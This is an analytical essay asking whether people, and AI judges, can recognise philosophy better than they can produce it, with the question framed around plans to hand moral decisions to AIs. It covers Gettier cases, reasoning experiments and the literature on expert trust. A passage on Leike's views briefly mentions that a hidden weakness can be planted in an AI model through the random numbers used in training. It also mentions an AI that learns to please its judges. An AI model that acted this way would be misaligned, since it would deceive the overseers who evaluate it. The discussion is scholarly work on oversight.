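# Whether the ability to recognise good philosophy keeps pace with the ability to produce it

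## What it means to recognise and to produce good philosophy

Recognising good philosophy and producing it are different abilities. A student who could never have written a great work of moral philosophy may still see that it is better than the other books on the reading list. Referees, examiners and prize committees regularly judge work that they could not have written. It is much less clear how far above their own level people can judge, or whether experts can judge as far above theirs as beginners can. The question now has some practical importance because some people hope to build AI systems that do philosophy better than any human, and someone would have to be able to tell whether they had succeeded.

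Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy graduate who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, gave an optimistic answer in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He wrote that, in general, "one's ability to recognize good philosophy surpasses their ability to perform good philosophy." His example is the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit, whose work is easier to recognise as very good than to match. Adelstein allows that the pattern might not hold as competence grows. But since it holds in other fields and seems to hold in philosophy, he thinks it would be "a bit surprising if it abruptly stopped at some point."

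His plan for developing philosophically competent AIs depends on the claim. In a companion essay, *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), he argues that people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think hard about ethics. Nobody can check such an AI's answers to ethical questions by looking up the right ones, so he proposes that human philosophers assess AIs for philosophical competence, that developers use the assessments to build better AIs, and that these AIs then assess their even better successors.

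### Production, recognition and the gap

Production means coming up with good reasoning oneself, by finding the argument, distinction or counterexample. A person's or system's competence is the level of work it can produce. Recognition means telling better reasoning from worse when someone else presents it, and the judge is the person or system doing this.

If a judge can produce work up to level c and can tell better work from worse up to level r, the gap between recognition and production is r − c. Adelstein claims that this gap is positive for people today, and his plan depends on it staying positive as c rises. Nobody has a scale for measuring philosophical quality, so the letters are only shorthand. The gap can shrink even as a judge gets better at recognising good work, if c rises faster than r.

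In a post excerpted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a "huge cognitive difference" between nodding along to a text and generating one. He says a reader easily accepts an approximate word where a writer would have looked for the right one. He also doubts that even experts have a good sense of everything they are responding to when they choose their words. These remarks support the distinction between recognising and producing good philosophy, but they give little support to Adelstein's claim that recognition is "easier". Nodding along is certainly easier than writing, but it may also be less accurate, and the gap between the two abilities is a matter of accuracy.

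Schwitzgebel's main point is that readers rely on who wrote a piece and which journal accepted it as evidence of its quality. He thinks they have to, because they have little time and grasp the nuances less well when a topic is even slightly outside their speciality. One commenter at Daily Nous described reading a hard passage by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and having no confidence that it made sense. The commenter realised only then how much they had trusted difficult human authors to be worth the effort. This complicates the Parfit example, because most people who know that Parfit is very good also know that other philosophers say so. A fair test of recognition would give the judge only the text.

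### Four tasks under one name

The word "recognition" covers at least four tasks, and a judge may be good at one of them and poor at another.

The simplest form of recognition is ranking two pieces by quality. *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026), by Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, announces a contest for primarily AI-generated essays. A committee that includes David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves will judge the essays, with results due at the end of January. The committee could rank the entries correctly even if all of them were bad.

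To spot an error, a judge has to identify the step that fails, but does not need an opinion on how good the piece is overall.

Accepting only good work is harder than either, since the judge has to apply a standard and catch every serious flaw, including flaws the author never noticed. A judge who approves nothing will never make a false acceptance, which is the approval of bad work, so the task is only interesting if the judge also approves a fair share of the good work. Adelstein suggests several checks before any handover of decisions, including a survey asking professional philosophers whether AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans. The answers would rank AIs against humans, but he wants to use them for something closer to acceptance.

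Last, the judge may have to tell whether a conclusion is true. This is different from judging how well it is argued, because a brilliant argument can have a false conclusion and a hopeless argument can have a true one. Adelstein wants his judges to grade the reasoning and not to reward agreement with their own views, so he isn't asking them to decide whether the conclusion is true.

### An illustration from the theory of knowledge

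A short and famous argument shows how the tasks separate. On a traditional definition, a person S knows a proposition P if and only if:

1. P is true,
2. S believes that P, and
3. S is justified in believing that P.

In the three-page paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) argued that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge. He started by assuming that a person can be justified in believing something false. He also assumed that justification carries over in deduction: if S is justified in believing P, deduces Q from P and accepts Q as a result, then S is justified in believing Q.

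Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he is unaware of either fact. His conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has good reason to believe it. But he does not know it, because the coins in his own pocket make it true, and he has never counted them.

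Gettier adds a second case with the same structure. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Smith has no idea where Brown is, but he picks a city at random and deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. In fact, Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

Suppose a bright first-year student reads the paper alongside a rival attack on the same definition. The rival argument is that people once believed, with good reason, that the sun goes round the earth, but did not know it, so knowledge is not justified true belief. This fails because the belief was false and the definition requires truth. The student would rightly put Gettier first, although she would never have thought of the coins herself. Such cases were evidently hard for anyone to think of, since A. J. Ayer in 1956 and Roderick Chisholm in 1957 had each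 published a version of the definition that falls to them. Yet the story takes only a few minutes to follow. This gives Adelstein a very good example of the ability to recognise good philosophy running ahead of the ability to produce it.

She may still judge correctly when the error is simple. Suppose someone alters the story so that Smith has nine coins. His conclusion is then false, so the definition correctly implies that he lacks knowledge, and the case is not a counterexample. An attentive student will catch this. She is more likely to miss how much the original case depends on the two assumptions, especially if a careless author has left them unstated. The lecture notes *Supplement to Lectures on Gettier’s “Is JTB Knowledge?”* describe an older conception of knowledge, on which it has to follow by strict deduction from self-evident premises. On that conception a justified belief cannot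 be false, so someone who holds it will say that Smith was never justified in believing that Jones would get the job, and will reject the counterexample.

The student does worse at deciding whether to accept a definition. Suppose she is shown a well-known repair called "no false lemmas" (a lemma is an intermediate step in an argument), which defines knowledge as justified true belief that does not rest on any false step. The repair deals with both of Gettier's cases, because Smith reasons through a falsehood each time, first about who will get the job and then about who owns a Ford. The student correctly ranks the new definition above the old one, but she also approves it, because she looks for a mistake and finds none.

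But suppose that Smith glances into a field, sees a woolly shape, and immediately believes that there is a sheep in the field. The shape is a dog, though a real sheep is lying out of sight behind a hedge. Smith's belief is true and reasonable, but it still does not look like knowledge, and he has not obviously reasoned his way to it through anything false. A defender of the repair can reply that he silently relied on the false thought that the shape was a sheep. If the objection stands, though, the student has made a false acceptance without any mistake in ranking. To avoid it, she would have had to produce some philosophy herself, by inventing this counterexample or a similar one.

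Professional philosophers are in a similar position. PhilPapers' *The Gettier Problem* describes a literature full of attempts to defend a definition of this general kind and claims that the defences fail. At least some of those philosophers have wrongly approved or rejected work.

On the question of truth, most readers grant Gettier's narrow conclusion that the three conditions are not sufficient for knowledge. But Hetherington (2016), in *Gettier problem*, reports that philosophers now question whether the standard intuitions about such cases are as well justified as long supposed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* reports that philosophers generally agree the cases show something about knowledge, but do not agree on exactly what. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, no analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance,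 and some specialists doubt that knowledge can be analysed at all. So some readers can rank these papers reliably and check them line by line, but still cannot say what knowledge is.

Conversely, a student who rejects the traditional definition only because his teacher told him to may be right about the conclusion but unable to follow the argument.

For this reason, each task has its own gap, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the others. Adelstein's remark about Parfit is evidence about ranking, but he ultimately hopes for AIs that find the right answers to moral questions, or at least come closer to them than people do.

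### How the gap could fail

Adelstein says it would be surprising if the ability to recognise good philosophy abruptly stopped exceeding the ability to produce it, and he seems right. If judges up to some level of competence could recognise work much better than their own, but slightly more competent judges could not recognise any work better than their own, something special about that level would have to explain the change, and nobody has said what it might be.

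The gap could also narrow gradually, which his argument does not rule out. Suppose that a judge can recognise work one unit above its own level, that the next judge is one unit better but can recognise work only half a unit above its own level, and that the gap halves again at every step. The total climb is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never exceeds two units however many judges take part, even though progress never stops abruptly. The halving is invented, and a gap that shrank more slowly might allow a climb without limit. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for a podcast, is sceptical that having AIs evaluate AIs in this repeated way works as well as it needs to, according to Forethought's summary of the conversation. His doubt need not involve a sudden stop either.

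Or the gap may never have existed in philosophy. A reader commenting on the essay at Forethought quoted the claim about recognition and asked, "Why do we think this is true?" People who think they recognise better philosophy might be responding to a famous name, confident prose, or a conclusion they already liked. If so, there was never a gap that could narrow or end, and philosophy is unlike the other fields where recognition succeeds. Adelstein's inference starts from the premise that the pattern "seems to hold in philosophy", which he supports with little beyond the Parfit example.

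There are three main views on whether recognition keeps pace with production. Adelstein thinks that recognition stays ahead, in philosophy as elsewhere, and will probably continue to do so as competence rises. A second view is that recognising good work takes the same skill as producing it, so a judge can recognise little or no good work above its own level. A third view is that recognition stays ahead only where there is an outside check, meaning a test that does not rest on the judge's own opinion, such as an experiment or a formal proof check. Wei Dai expresses a related worry in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, where he contrasts philosophy with AI-generated pictures of hands, which anyone can see are wrong.

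## The view that recognition stays ahead of production

Adelstein gives his reason for thinking that recognition will stay ahead of production in a single sentence. Written out in full, the argument is something like this:

1. In other fields, people can recognise better work than they can produce.
2. The same seems to be true in philosophy, as the example of Parfit suggests.
3. This has been true at every level of competence so far.
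4. A pattern that has held at every level so far is unlikely to stop abruptly at some higher level.
5. So philosophers or AIs more competent than anyone alive today will probably also recognise better philosophy than they can produce.

He doesn't state the third premise, but he needs it, since a pattern can stop at some level only if it held at the levels below. He is also fairly cautious about where this leads, giving odds of about 60% that people could, in principle, develop AIs able to answer important moral questions correctly, with all the routes he considers combined.

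The argument relies on two inductions from observed cases to unobserved ones. The first is that recognition is ahead of production in other fields, so it probably is in philosophy too. The second is that recognition is ahead for students and professors, so it probably will be for judges far better than either.

The induction from other fields to philosophy works only if philosophy shares whatever makes recognition easier in those fields. The number of fields matters much less. If recognition stayed ahead in a thousand fields only because each had an outside check, that would be weak evidence about a field without one. Adelstein also offers the Parfit example as direct evidence about philosophy. But it is only one example, and readers' opinion of Parfit may come partly from his reputation, so Adelstein's argument still depends heavily on the other fields.

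The level-to-level induction works only if the levels people have observed are a good guide to higher ones, and the evidence gets thinner towards the top. A first-year student can practise judging on plenty of philosophy better than her own, but the best philosopher has none, except perhaps work that is better in some particular respect. So nobody has been able to find out how far above their own level the best philosophers can judge, and Adelstein's plan depends on judges at least as good as they are.

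An explanation of why recognition stays ahead of production would make both inductions much stronger. One could then ask whether it applies to philosophy and whether it still applies at high levels of competence.

### Searching and checking

The usual explanation is that a writer has to search through many possible arguments, while a reader only has to follow one. If an argument has six steps and ten plausible options at each, a writer who tried combinations blindly would have a million to get through, but a reader would have only six steps to check. More generally, with n steps and b options at each, there are b^n combinations to search but only n steps to check.

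Good philosophers can sense which moves are hopeless, which makes b smaller. But b^n grows much faster than n for any b above one, so the difference in work between searching and checking increases as arguments get longer. If better philosophy tends to involve longer arguments, or arguments that are harder to find, recognition should have an advantage at high levels too. This is probably the best support for the level-to-level induction, but it assumes that individual steps do not become much harder to check as the philosophy gets better, which may be false.

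Gettier's paper fits the explanation well. Someone had to search among all the stories one could tell about beliefs to find his counterexample, but a reader only has to compare one story with three conditions to check it.

Because a philosopher's time is limited, a difference in effort between finding and checking an argument can become a difference between the level of work she can produce and the level she can recognise. An argument that would take her two hundred years to find is in practice above the level she can produce, even if she could follow it in an afternoon. If an argument would take her two weeks to find and one to check, checking is still easier, but that does not help her judge work she could not produce.

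The explanation also fits some kinds of recognition better than others. Following an argument's steps is a good way to spot a bad step, but avoiding a false acceptance may require finding a counterexample, such as the sheep behind the hedge, and that is itself a search. A defender can reply that critics can do the searching for the judge. A judge who would never have thought of the sheep may see at once that it is a problem when a critic describes it. If recognising a good objection is also easier than producing one, a judge with good critics can accept work more safely than a judge who works alone.

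### The general claim

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have defended a general version of this view. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth reports that Paul Christiano, one of these researchers, has sometimes summed up his view as "verification is easier than generation". Wentworth suspects that Christiano's underlying intuition is somewhat stronger: that verifying solutions is generally easy.

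The comparative claim that recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it is different from the claim that recognising it is easy. Someone who buys a refrigerator with a hidden fault learns that verification is not always easy, but she would have had far more trouble building a refrigerator herself. Similarly, a critic who shows that philosophers often misjudge arguments has shown that recognition is not trivial, but to refute the comparative claim the critic must show that recognition is as hard as production. The comparative claim is therefore hard to refute, but it also implies less than it may seem to, because a judge could be much better at judging philosophy than at writing it and still approve a third of the bad work.

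Jan Leike (2022), then working on alignment at OpenAI, defended the comparative claim at more length in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He called it a very general principle and went through the fields where he thinks it holds. Most computer scientists believe it holds for a large class of formal problems. He argues that it also holds for any sport worth watching, because the audience must be able to tell who is winning and who is playing brilliantly, while playing well must be hard enough for the best players to stand out. Shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Companies spend much less effort assessing employees than the employees spend on their jobs, and if the assessments were worthless, companies that skipped them should be doing better than the rest.

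His most interesting case is academic research, which he admits is notoriously hard to evaluate. He cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, that compared the decisions of different reviewing committees. He estimates that a paper takes more than a thousand hours to write and that four reviews of it take about twelve hours in total. Yet the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, and on accepting the most highly rated papers 94% of the time.

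The 77% agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds. If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would both accept 1/16 of them and both reject 9/16, so they would agree on 62.5%. Committees can also agree because they share a mistake. And the reviewers at such a conference mostly write papers of the same kind, so the experiment shows that they can judge work at roughly their own level with little effort, but not that they can judge work above it, as Adelstein's argument requires.

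Leike names some exceptions to the principle. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is your signature. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether a string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. He adds that work may be much harder to evaluate when its author is trying to fool the judge. Someone can plant a hidden weakness in an AI model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, for example, and a reviewer who has never heard of this trick will miss it. He also leaves open how much easier evaluation is than production when reviewers get no feedback from the real world. If they may not run a piece of code because it might be dangerous, he thinks rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

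Philosophers usually have no equivalent of running the code, so this last doubt applies to them with some force. The doubt about deception applies less to ordinary philosophers, who mostly believe their own arguments, but it would apply to an AI that had learned to please its judges.

Leike also considers an AI with a reliable "intuition" that it can't explain, which leaves the judge with no steps to follow. He says the judge should reject work that comes without evidence, even though some of it will be good. This is a reasonable way to avoid false acceptances, but it may exclude a lot of good philosophy, because many arguments eventually rest on an intuition that the author can't defend any further.

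There is some evidence that critics can help a judge. In one experiment, people found 50% more flaws with an AI model's help than without it, although the task was not hard for humans and the model was no better at it than they were. Leike wonders whether the people were not being very careful on their own. If so, the critic mostly made up for inattention, and the result is little evidence that critics help judges find flaws they could not have found themselves. Adelstein compares his own plan to scalable oversight, the research programme that includes experiments like this. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike describes scalable oversight as training AIs to help people supervise AIs, and says a common theme in it is that evaluation should be easier than generation.

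### People judging their own arguments

Psychologists have directly tested something close to the claim about recognition. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) asked whether people judge an argument better when they think someone else wrote it. They recruited 237 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each of five short logic problems, participants chose one of five answers and explained their choice in writing.

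The participants then saw the problems again, each with an answer and an explanation that supposedly came from another participant, and could change their minds. On one problem, the answer and explanation were actually the participant's own. Suppose that Anna had chosen B and explained why. The experimenters told her that she had chosen C, and presented B and her explanation as another participant's. C was the right answer if B was wrong, and the most common wrong answer if B was right.

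About half of the participants (53%) later said they had noticed something, and the experimenters left them out of the main analysis. Of the remaining 108, 56% rejected their own argument. People who had originally been wrong did so more often (66%) than people who had been right (41%). The share with the right answer rose from 41% to 62%.

Some of that rise comes from the design. Everyone who had been wrong was told that they had given the right answer, so they could improve just by keeping it. If people had rejected their own arguments 56% of the time regardless of quality, about 51% would have ended up with the right answer. The difference between 66% and 41% is better evidence that people responded to the quality of the arguments.

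A second experiment, with 174 participants, tested whether people simply do better when they see a problem again. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change the answer. Later, the experimenters showed them their own arguments as if a stranger had written them. Writing the argument did not help. Among those who did not notice the swap, 24% of the people with a right answer had changed it while writing, as had 20% of those with a wrong one. When the same people judged their own arguments as a stranger's, they rejected 69% of the arguments for wrong answers and 43% of the arguments for right ones.

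This is good evidence that people judge arguments more accurately than they choose which arguments to produce. The argument was the same both times, so its quality can't explain the difference. But because participants were judging their own argument, the swapped problem did not test whether people can recognise work above their own level. The unswapped problems came closer, since participants who had been wrong saw an argument the experimenters had written for the right answer. On most of those problems too, people were more likely to reject arguments for wrong answers than for right ones.

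The Wason selection task is a better-known example. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, but many people choose E and 4. A vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule, while nothing on the back of the 4 could. Most people find this obvious once they hear it, although they did not think of it themselves. Trouche and colleagues cite a study of group reasoning by Moshman and Geil (1998) as evidence that people working on this task are convinced by arguments for the right answer, so one person who sees the point can be enough for a whole group to get it right.

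A defender has reason not to rely too heavily on these results. The judges were far from reliable, accepting 34% of their own arguments for wrong answers in one experiment and 31% in the other. They were also judging arguments against an answer they believed was their own. Trouche and colleagues say that people generally check an argument more carefully when they disagree with its conclusion, and become much less discriminating when they agree. So a philosopher who judges her opponents' arguments well might still judge her allies' arguments poorly.

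Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a news article about the study, points out that the people who noticed the swap tended to be those who had done well on the problems. A sceptic could conclude that some of the others weren't paying much attention. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had answered the swapped problem correctly reported noticing the swap, compared with 41% of those who had answered it wrongly. The main results therefore come disproportionately from weaker reasoners, and can't show whether stronger reasoners are also better at judging than producing.

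Trouche and colleagues explain their findings using cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that reasoning works best in conversation. A speaker can start with a weak argument and improve it if the listener objects, but a listener who accepts weak arguments risks believing something false. On this theory, people have a reason to be better at judging arguments than at producing them, and that reason isn't specific to logic problems.

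The theory also bears on the worry that people recognise Parfit by his reputation. Mercier and Sperber (2019) predicted that respect for a speaker would affect how hard people try to understand an argument, but not how they judge it after a given amount of effort. In an experiment they report, people received equally strong arguments from highly trusted and highly distrusted sources, and the source did not seem to affect their evaluations. If this carries over to philosophy, Parfit's fame may explain why people read him carefully, but not why they then think he is good. But many of those who admire Parfit have not read him carefully, and the result does not show that their admiration rests on more than his reputation.

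### Is philosophy like the other sciences?

All of this evidence comes from outside philosophy, so the defender still needs a reason to think it applies to philosophy. A view held by Timothy Williamson, a former Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, would provide one. According to the forum post *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, he thinks that philosophy is "neither queen nor handmaid of the sciences, just one more science". On his view, philosophy is like mathematics in not being a natural science, but it aims at knowledge of its subject, as mathematics and particle physics do, and its methods are not starkly different from theirs. Philosophers of knowledge study knowledge itself, not the word "knowledge", just as ornithologists study birds.

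Williamson usually argues for this by taking a supposed difference between philosophy and the sciences and replying that it misdescribes philosophy, misdescribes the sciences, or is real but minor. For example, he thinks that philosophy, like science, advances bit by bit through the work of thousands of researchers, some great and some mediocre, rather than through the disconnected visions of a few geniuses.

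If philosophers and scientists use broadly the same methods, whatever lets scientists recognise good work should be available to philosophers too. And if philosophy progresses gradually, judges would mostly assess small additions to debates they already understand, which are easier to judge than whole new systems.

But Williamson's view isn't quite enough to show that recognition stays ahead of production in philosophy. He holds that philosophy differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another, but they may differ a great deal in how easily people can recognise good work. Anyone who follows a proof step by step can check it, while experts may argue for decades about whether a food is bad for you. Philosophy could be an ordinary science in Williamson's sense and still be one in which good work is especially hard to recognise. The forum post's author is more hopeful, concluding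 that if Williamson is right, AIs that can automate the sciences can automate philosophy too. However, the author thinks Wei Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson. Wei Dai doubts that the same methods would work equally well for both.

### What a defender can say to a sceptical reader

The Forethought reader who asked why anyone should think that recognition surpasses production added that this was "not at all obvious". The reader also complained more generally that Adelstein treats philosophy as something people do mostly by thinking. The reader believes that even questions observation can't settle are usually answered with the help of evidence. Adelstein says we know that stars go on existing after they leave the visible universe. The reader agrees, but says we know this from a physical theory supported by a great deal of evidence, and that ethics is no different.

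This complaint is less damaging to the view than it looks. If philosophers make progress through evidence, then philosophy is more like the sciences, and the induction from other domains to philosophy is safer. But a judge then can't always assess philosophy just by reading it, since she may also need to know a lot about the world.

The request for a reason to believe the starting premise is more serious. A defender can point to the Gettier case and to the experiments on reasoning, where people accept good arguments they failed to find. A defender can also adapt Leike's argument about alignment research. If such research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, he says, someone who found a solution could not convince anyone else to use it, because nobody else would know whether it was any good. Every developer would have to find a solution alone. Similarly, each philosopher would have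 to rediscover every good argument before seeing that it was good. Yet thousands of students learn Gettier's argument every year, and almost none could have invented it.

But students can learn bad arguments in the same way. The fact that people come to accept arguments they could not have produced doesn't show that recognition runs ahead unless they accept good arguments more often than bad ones. In the experiments on logic problems, the psychologists could measure this because they knew the right answers. In philosophy, a defender of this view has to find cases where it is fairly clear in retrospect who was right.

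Adelstein offers one such case, though he uses it to argue that people have some philosophical knowledge. He thinks philosophers today plausibly know that logical positivism is false, although a number of serious philosophers once believed it. Logical positivists held, roughly, that a statement about the world is meaningless unless experience could in principle confirm it. One familiar objection is that experience could not confirm that principle either. A student can understand the objection in a minute, and most philosophers now regard the strict form of the doctrine as a mistake. The defender would expect this if philosophers can recognise a good objection that someone else produces. But the positivists who approved the doctrine were highly competent philosophers too.

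## The view that recognising good work takes the same skill as producing it

If judging philosophy takes the same skill as writing it, the logical positivists' mistake is easy to explain, because they checked their doctrine with the same abilities they had used to produce it. On this view, critics may not help a judge much either, since she would need the same skill to judge their criticisms.

### Plato's doctor

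The classic argument for this view comes from Plato's *Charmides*. Critias, one of the speakers, proposes that the virtue of temperance is a "science of science", or roughly a knowledge of what is and isn't knowledge. Socrates asks whether someone who had only this could tell a real doctor from a man pretending to be one. His answer is something like this:

1. Medicine differs from other kinds of knowledge because it is about health and disease.
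2. So to test a doctor, one has to ask whether what he says about health and disease is true, and whether he treats it correctly.
3. Nobody can answer these questions without knowing medicine.
4. So only a doctor can tell whether someone else is a doctor.

Socrates applies the same reasoning to every other craft. He concludes only that if temperance is just knowledge of knowledge, it can't pick out the real doctors. But the third premise does not depend on Critias's definition, and it implies that there is no general skill of recognising good work across subjects. Socrates does suggest that knowledge of knowledge might help someone question others more effectively, but only about things they have learnt themselves.

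The third premise is too strong for medicine, because a patient who knows no medicine can still notice that one doctor's patients recover and another's don't. It is more plausible for philosophy, because philosophy has no similar outcome that a non-expert could use to judge the work.

Socrates' argument also doesn't cover levels of skill. Even if only doctors can judge doctors, a mediocre doctor might still recognise a brilliant one. The argument therefore supports the claim that recognising good work takes the same kind of skill as producing it, but the gap between the two concerns how much skill each takes.

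A defender could try to fill this gap by arguing that anyone who can recognise excellent philosophy can also produce it, by writing drafts and discarding the bad ones until one is excellent. Someone who can't produce excellent work must therefore be unable to recognise it. This argument is reasonable if a fair share of the person's drafts would be excellent, but it fails wherever the hard part of philosophy is the search for an excellent draft.

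### The credentials problem

C. Thi Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020) sets out Michael Cholbi's 2007 version of Plato's problem for moral experts. Cholbi defines a moral expert roughly as someone who very reliably gives correct moral advice. According to *A plea for moral deference*, the most basic objection to moral deference is that there are no moral experts. Cholbi doesn't need that objection, since he grants that moral experts can exist and that other experts can identify them.

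Cholbi thinks that people who need a moral expert can't identify one, and calls this the credentials problem. Suppose a man is deciding whether to move his mother into a care home against her wishes, and two friends give him opposite advice. He can't tell which advice is correct unless he already knows the answer. He could compare their reasons instead, but telling good moral reasons from bad ones also takes good moral judgement. If his judgement were good enough for that, Cholbi thinks, he wouldn't need the advice.

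In a later chapter, *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018), Cholbi argues that part of moral expertise is knowing the correct or best moral theory. That seems to make the problem worse, because the man would then have to work out which friend has the right theory, and moral philosophers themselves disagree about which theory is right.

Sarah McGrath, who also writes on moral deference, observes that morality has no equivalent of an eye exam to show whose moral judgement is working properly. Nguyen points out that McGrath wants a test that people who disagree could all accept, whereas Cholbi asks only whether one person could find a moral expert for himself. A conservative and a progressive might each find an adviser they have reason to trust and still be unable to settle their dispute, because neither would accept the other's adviser. Nguyen thinks McGrath's problem is insurmountable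 in any field that lacks independent tests. If so, it is a serious difficulty for Adelstein's plan, because philosophers with different moral views might disagree about which AIs are the better philosophers.

However, Nguyen rejects Cholbi's conclusion that moral advice is useless. Cholbi assumes that people are either complete novices or experts who need no help, but most people are in between. Trained musicians often ask other musicians which albums to buy. A man who knows he is insensitive about race can rely on a friend who has shown good judgement about everything else. The credentials problem affects only someone with no moral judgement at all, and hardly anyone thinks of himself that way.

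### Can a judge recognise someone better?

The strongest argument against a gap is what Nguyen calls the agreement problem. Suppose a philosopher can test other people's judgements only against her own opinion. She then grades other philosophers by how often they agree with her, and counts every disagreement as their mistake. So she could recognise philosophers who are as good as she is but never anyone better, and r − c could not be more than zero.

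Nguyen replies that agreement can come afterwards. In one of his cases, an adviser keeps challenging a student with new arguments. The student usually decides these arguments are better than his own and changes his mind, and his old views come to seem naive. Since the better arguments keep coming from the adviser, the student has reason to think the adviser is the better philosopher. In another case, a friend shares someone's moral intuitions but explains them far better than he can.

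This reply seems right, and Gettier's readers come to admire his paper in the same way. It refutes the claim that nobody can ever recognise someone more skilled than themselves. But the student gives the adviser credit only for arguments he can appreciate once he hears them. If the adviser's best argument is too subtle for him, he will think it is bad. So the student's ability to recognise good work can exceed his ability to produce it, but only as far as he can follow the arguments, and we can't tell from the case how far that is.

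The reply also gives no way to tell a better philosopher from a more persuasive one. A sophist could keep giving the student arguments that seem better than his own, and the student's old views would seem just as naive in retrospect.

### Cognitive islands

In many fields, people would eventually catch the sophist. An axe-thrower who claims to be an expert has to hit the target, and a mechanic has to make the car start. Nguyen calls such fields "obvious" because an ordinary adult can tell whether the expert has succeeded. He calls other fields "subtle", such as number theory, where he says he can't tell a good proof from mechanically generated garbage.

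Outsiders can still assess some subtle fields through their connections with obvious ones. Most people can't judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. A subtle field with no such connection is a cognitive island, where only someone with expertise can evaluate the experts. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are likely examples, and perhaps philosophy too. He doesn't claim that any field is a perfect island, and isolation is a matter of degree.

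He argues that people on an island are vulnerable to what he calls a runaway echo chamber. The danger arises when three conditions hold:

1. A person relies on experts to check and reinforce her own abilities and beliefs.
2. She uses those same abilities and beliefs to decide who the experts are.
3. Nothing independent of her own abilities would show that she, or the experts as a group, had gone wrong.

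Suppose Maya, a philosophy student, takes counterexamples a little less seriously than she should. She is 60% confident in a simple moral theory that is false.

In the first round, Maya chooses between two supervisors. One defends the theory, and the other keeps raising counterexamples to it, which she finds slightly fussy. She picks the defender. She assumes that a good supervisor is right about such questions two times out of three, so his agreement doubles the odds she gives the theory, from 3:2 to 3:1, making her 75% confident in it.

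In the second round, she looks for a book on the subject. Her supervisor has taught her more reasons to discount counterexamples, so authors who rely on them now seem confused to her rather than fussy. The author she chooses seems clear-headed to her, and so accepts the theory. Her odds double again to 6:1, or about 86%.

In the third round, she sincerely looks for a critic who might prove her wrong. But she no longer takes critics who rely on counterexamples seriously. The critic she chooses suggests some small changes and accepts the rest. Her odds are now 12:1, so she is about 92% confident.

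Maya was not lazy or dishonest, and she asked for advice at every stage. But she would have picked people who agreed with her whether the theory was true or false, so their agreement was no evidence for it and she should still be 60% confident. Another student could start 60% confident that the theory is false, go through the same three rounds, and finish 92% confident of that. Each could cite three experts, and neither could tell from their own experience which of them was wrong.

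Most of Nguyen's examples are more extreme, such as racists who choose even angrier racists as their advisers. It's less clear that a small fault will usually grow as Maya's did. Nguyen says that using experts can improve a person's judgement if her abilities are already more right than wrong. Maya might have admired the other supervisor's work on free will, and so taken her counterexamples more seriously. Maya's fault grew because it affected how she chose her advisers, and a mistake about some narrower question might not have affected that choice. Philosophers also can't choose all their critics. A journal may send Maya's paper to a referee who loves counterexamples, though she may conclude that the referee has poor judgement.

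Nguyen describes computer models by Bert Baumgaertner in which people let everyone influence them, without filtering for expertise. This worked only when the more confident people were also more often correct. Otherwise, it spread whichever beliefs people held most stubbornly.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The best-known attempt to help a novice is Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He asks how someone with no usable opinions about a subject could have good reason to trust one expert over another, and discusses five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, other experts' assessments of them (including their qualifications), their interests and biases, and their track records.

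A novice often can't assess experts' arguments directly, because those arguments depend on claims that only experts can check. This is less of a problem in philosophy than in climate science, since anyone can follow the story of Smith and the coins. But someone who judges a philosophical argument directly relies on her own philosophical ability, which on this view limits how well she can judge.

Goldman also describes an indirect way for a novice to compare two experts. If one has an answer to every objection and the other often has none, the novice can infer that the first probably knows more, even if she can't tell whether the answers are any good. This is only weak evidence in philosophy, because experienced philosophers almost always have a reply. Goldman also warns that a skilled debater can seem better informed than she is.

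Counting experts is also harder than it looks. Suppose a novice already knows that one philosopher, X, believes a claim H, and then learns that a second, Y, believes it as well. On Goldman's analysis, Y's agreement multiplies the odds of H by

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities are 1 and the ratio is 1, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. The ratio is also 1 if Y follows X 80% of the time regardless of whether X is right. Y's agreement helps only if Y was more likely to agree with X when X was right than when X was wrong. Maya mistakenly used a ratio of 2, when the way she chose her advisers made it 1.

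David Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), accepts that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea, but denies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is true in general. He argues that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Even if he is right, that wouldn't help Maya's case, since her advisers agreed with her because she chose people who would.

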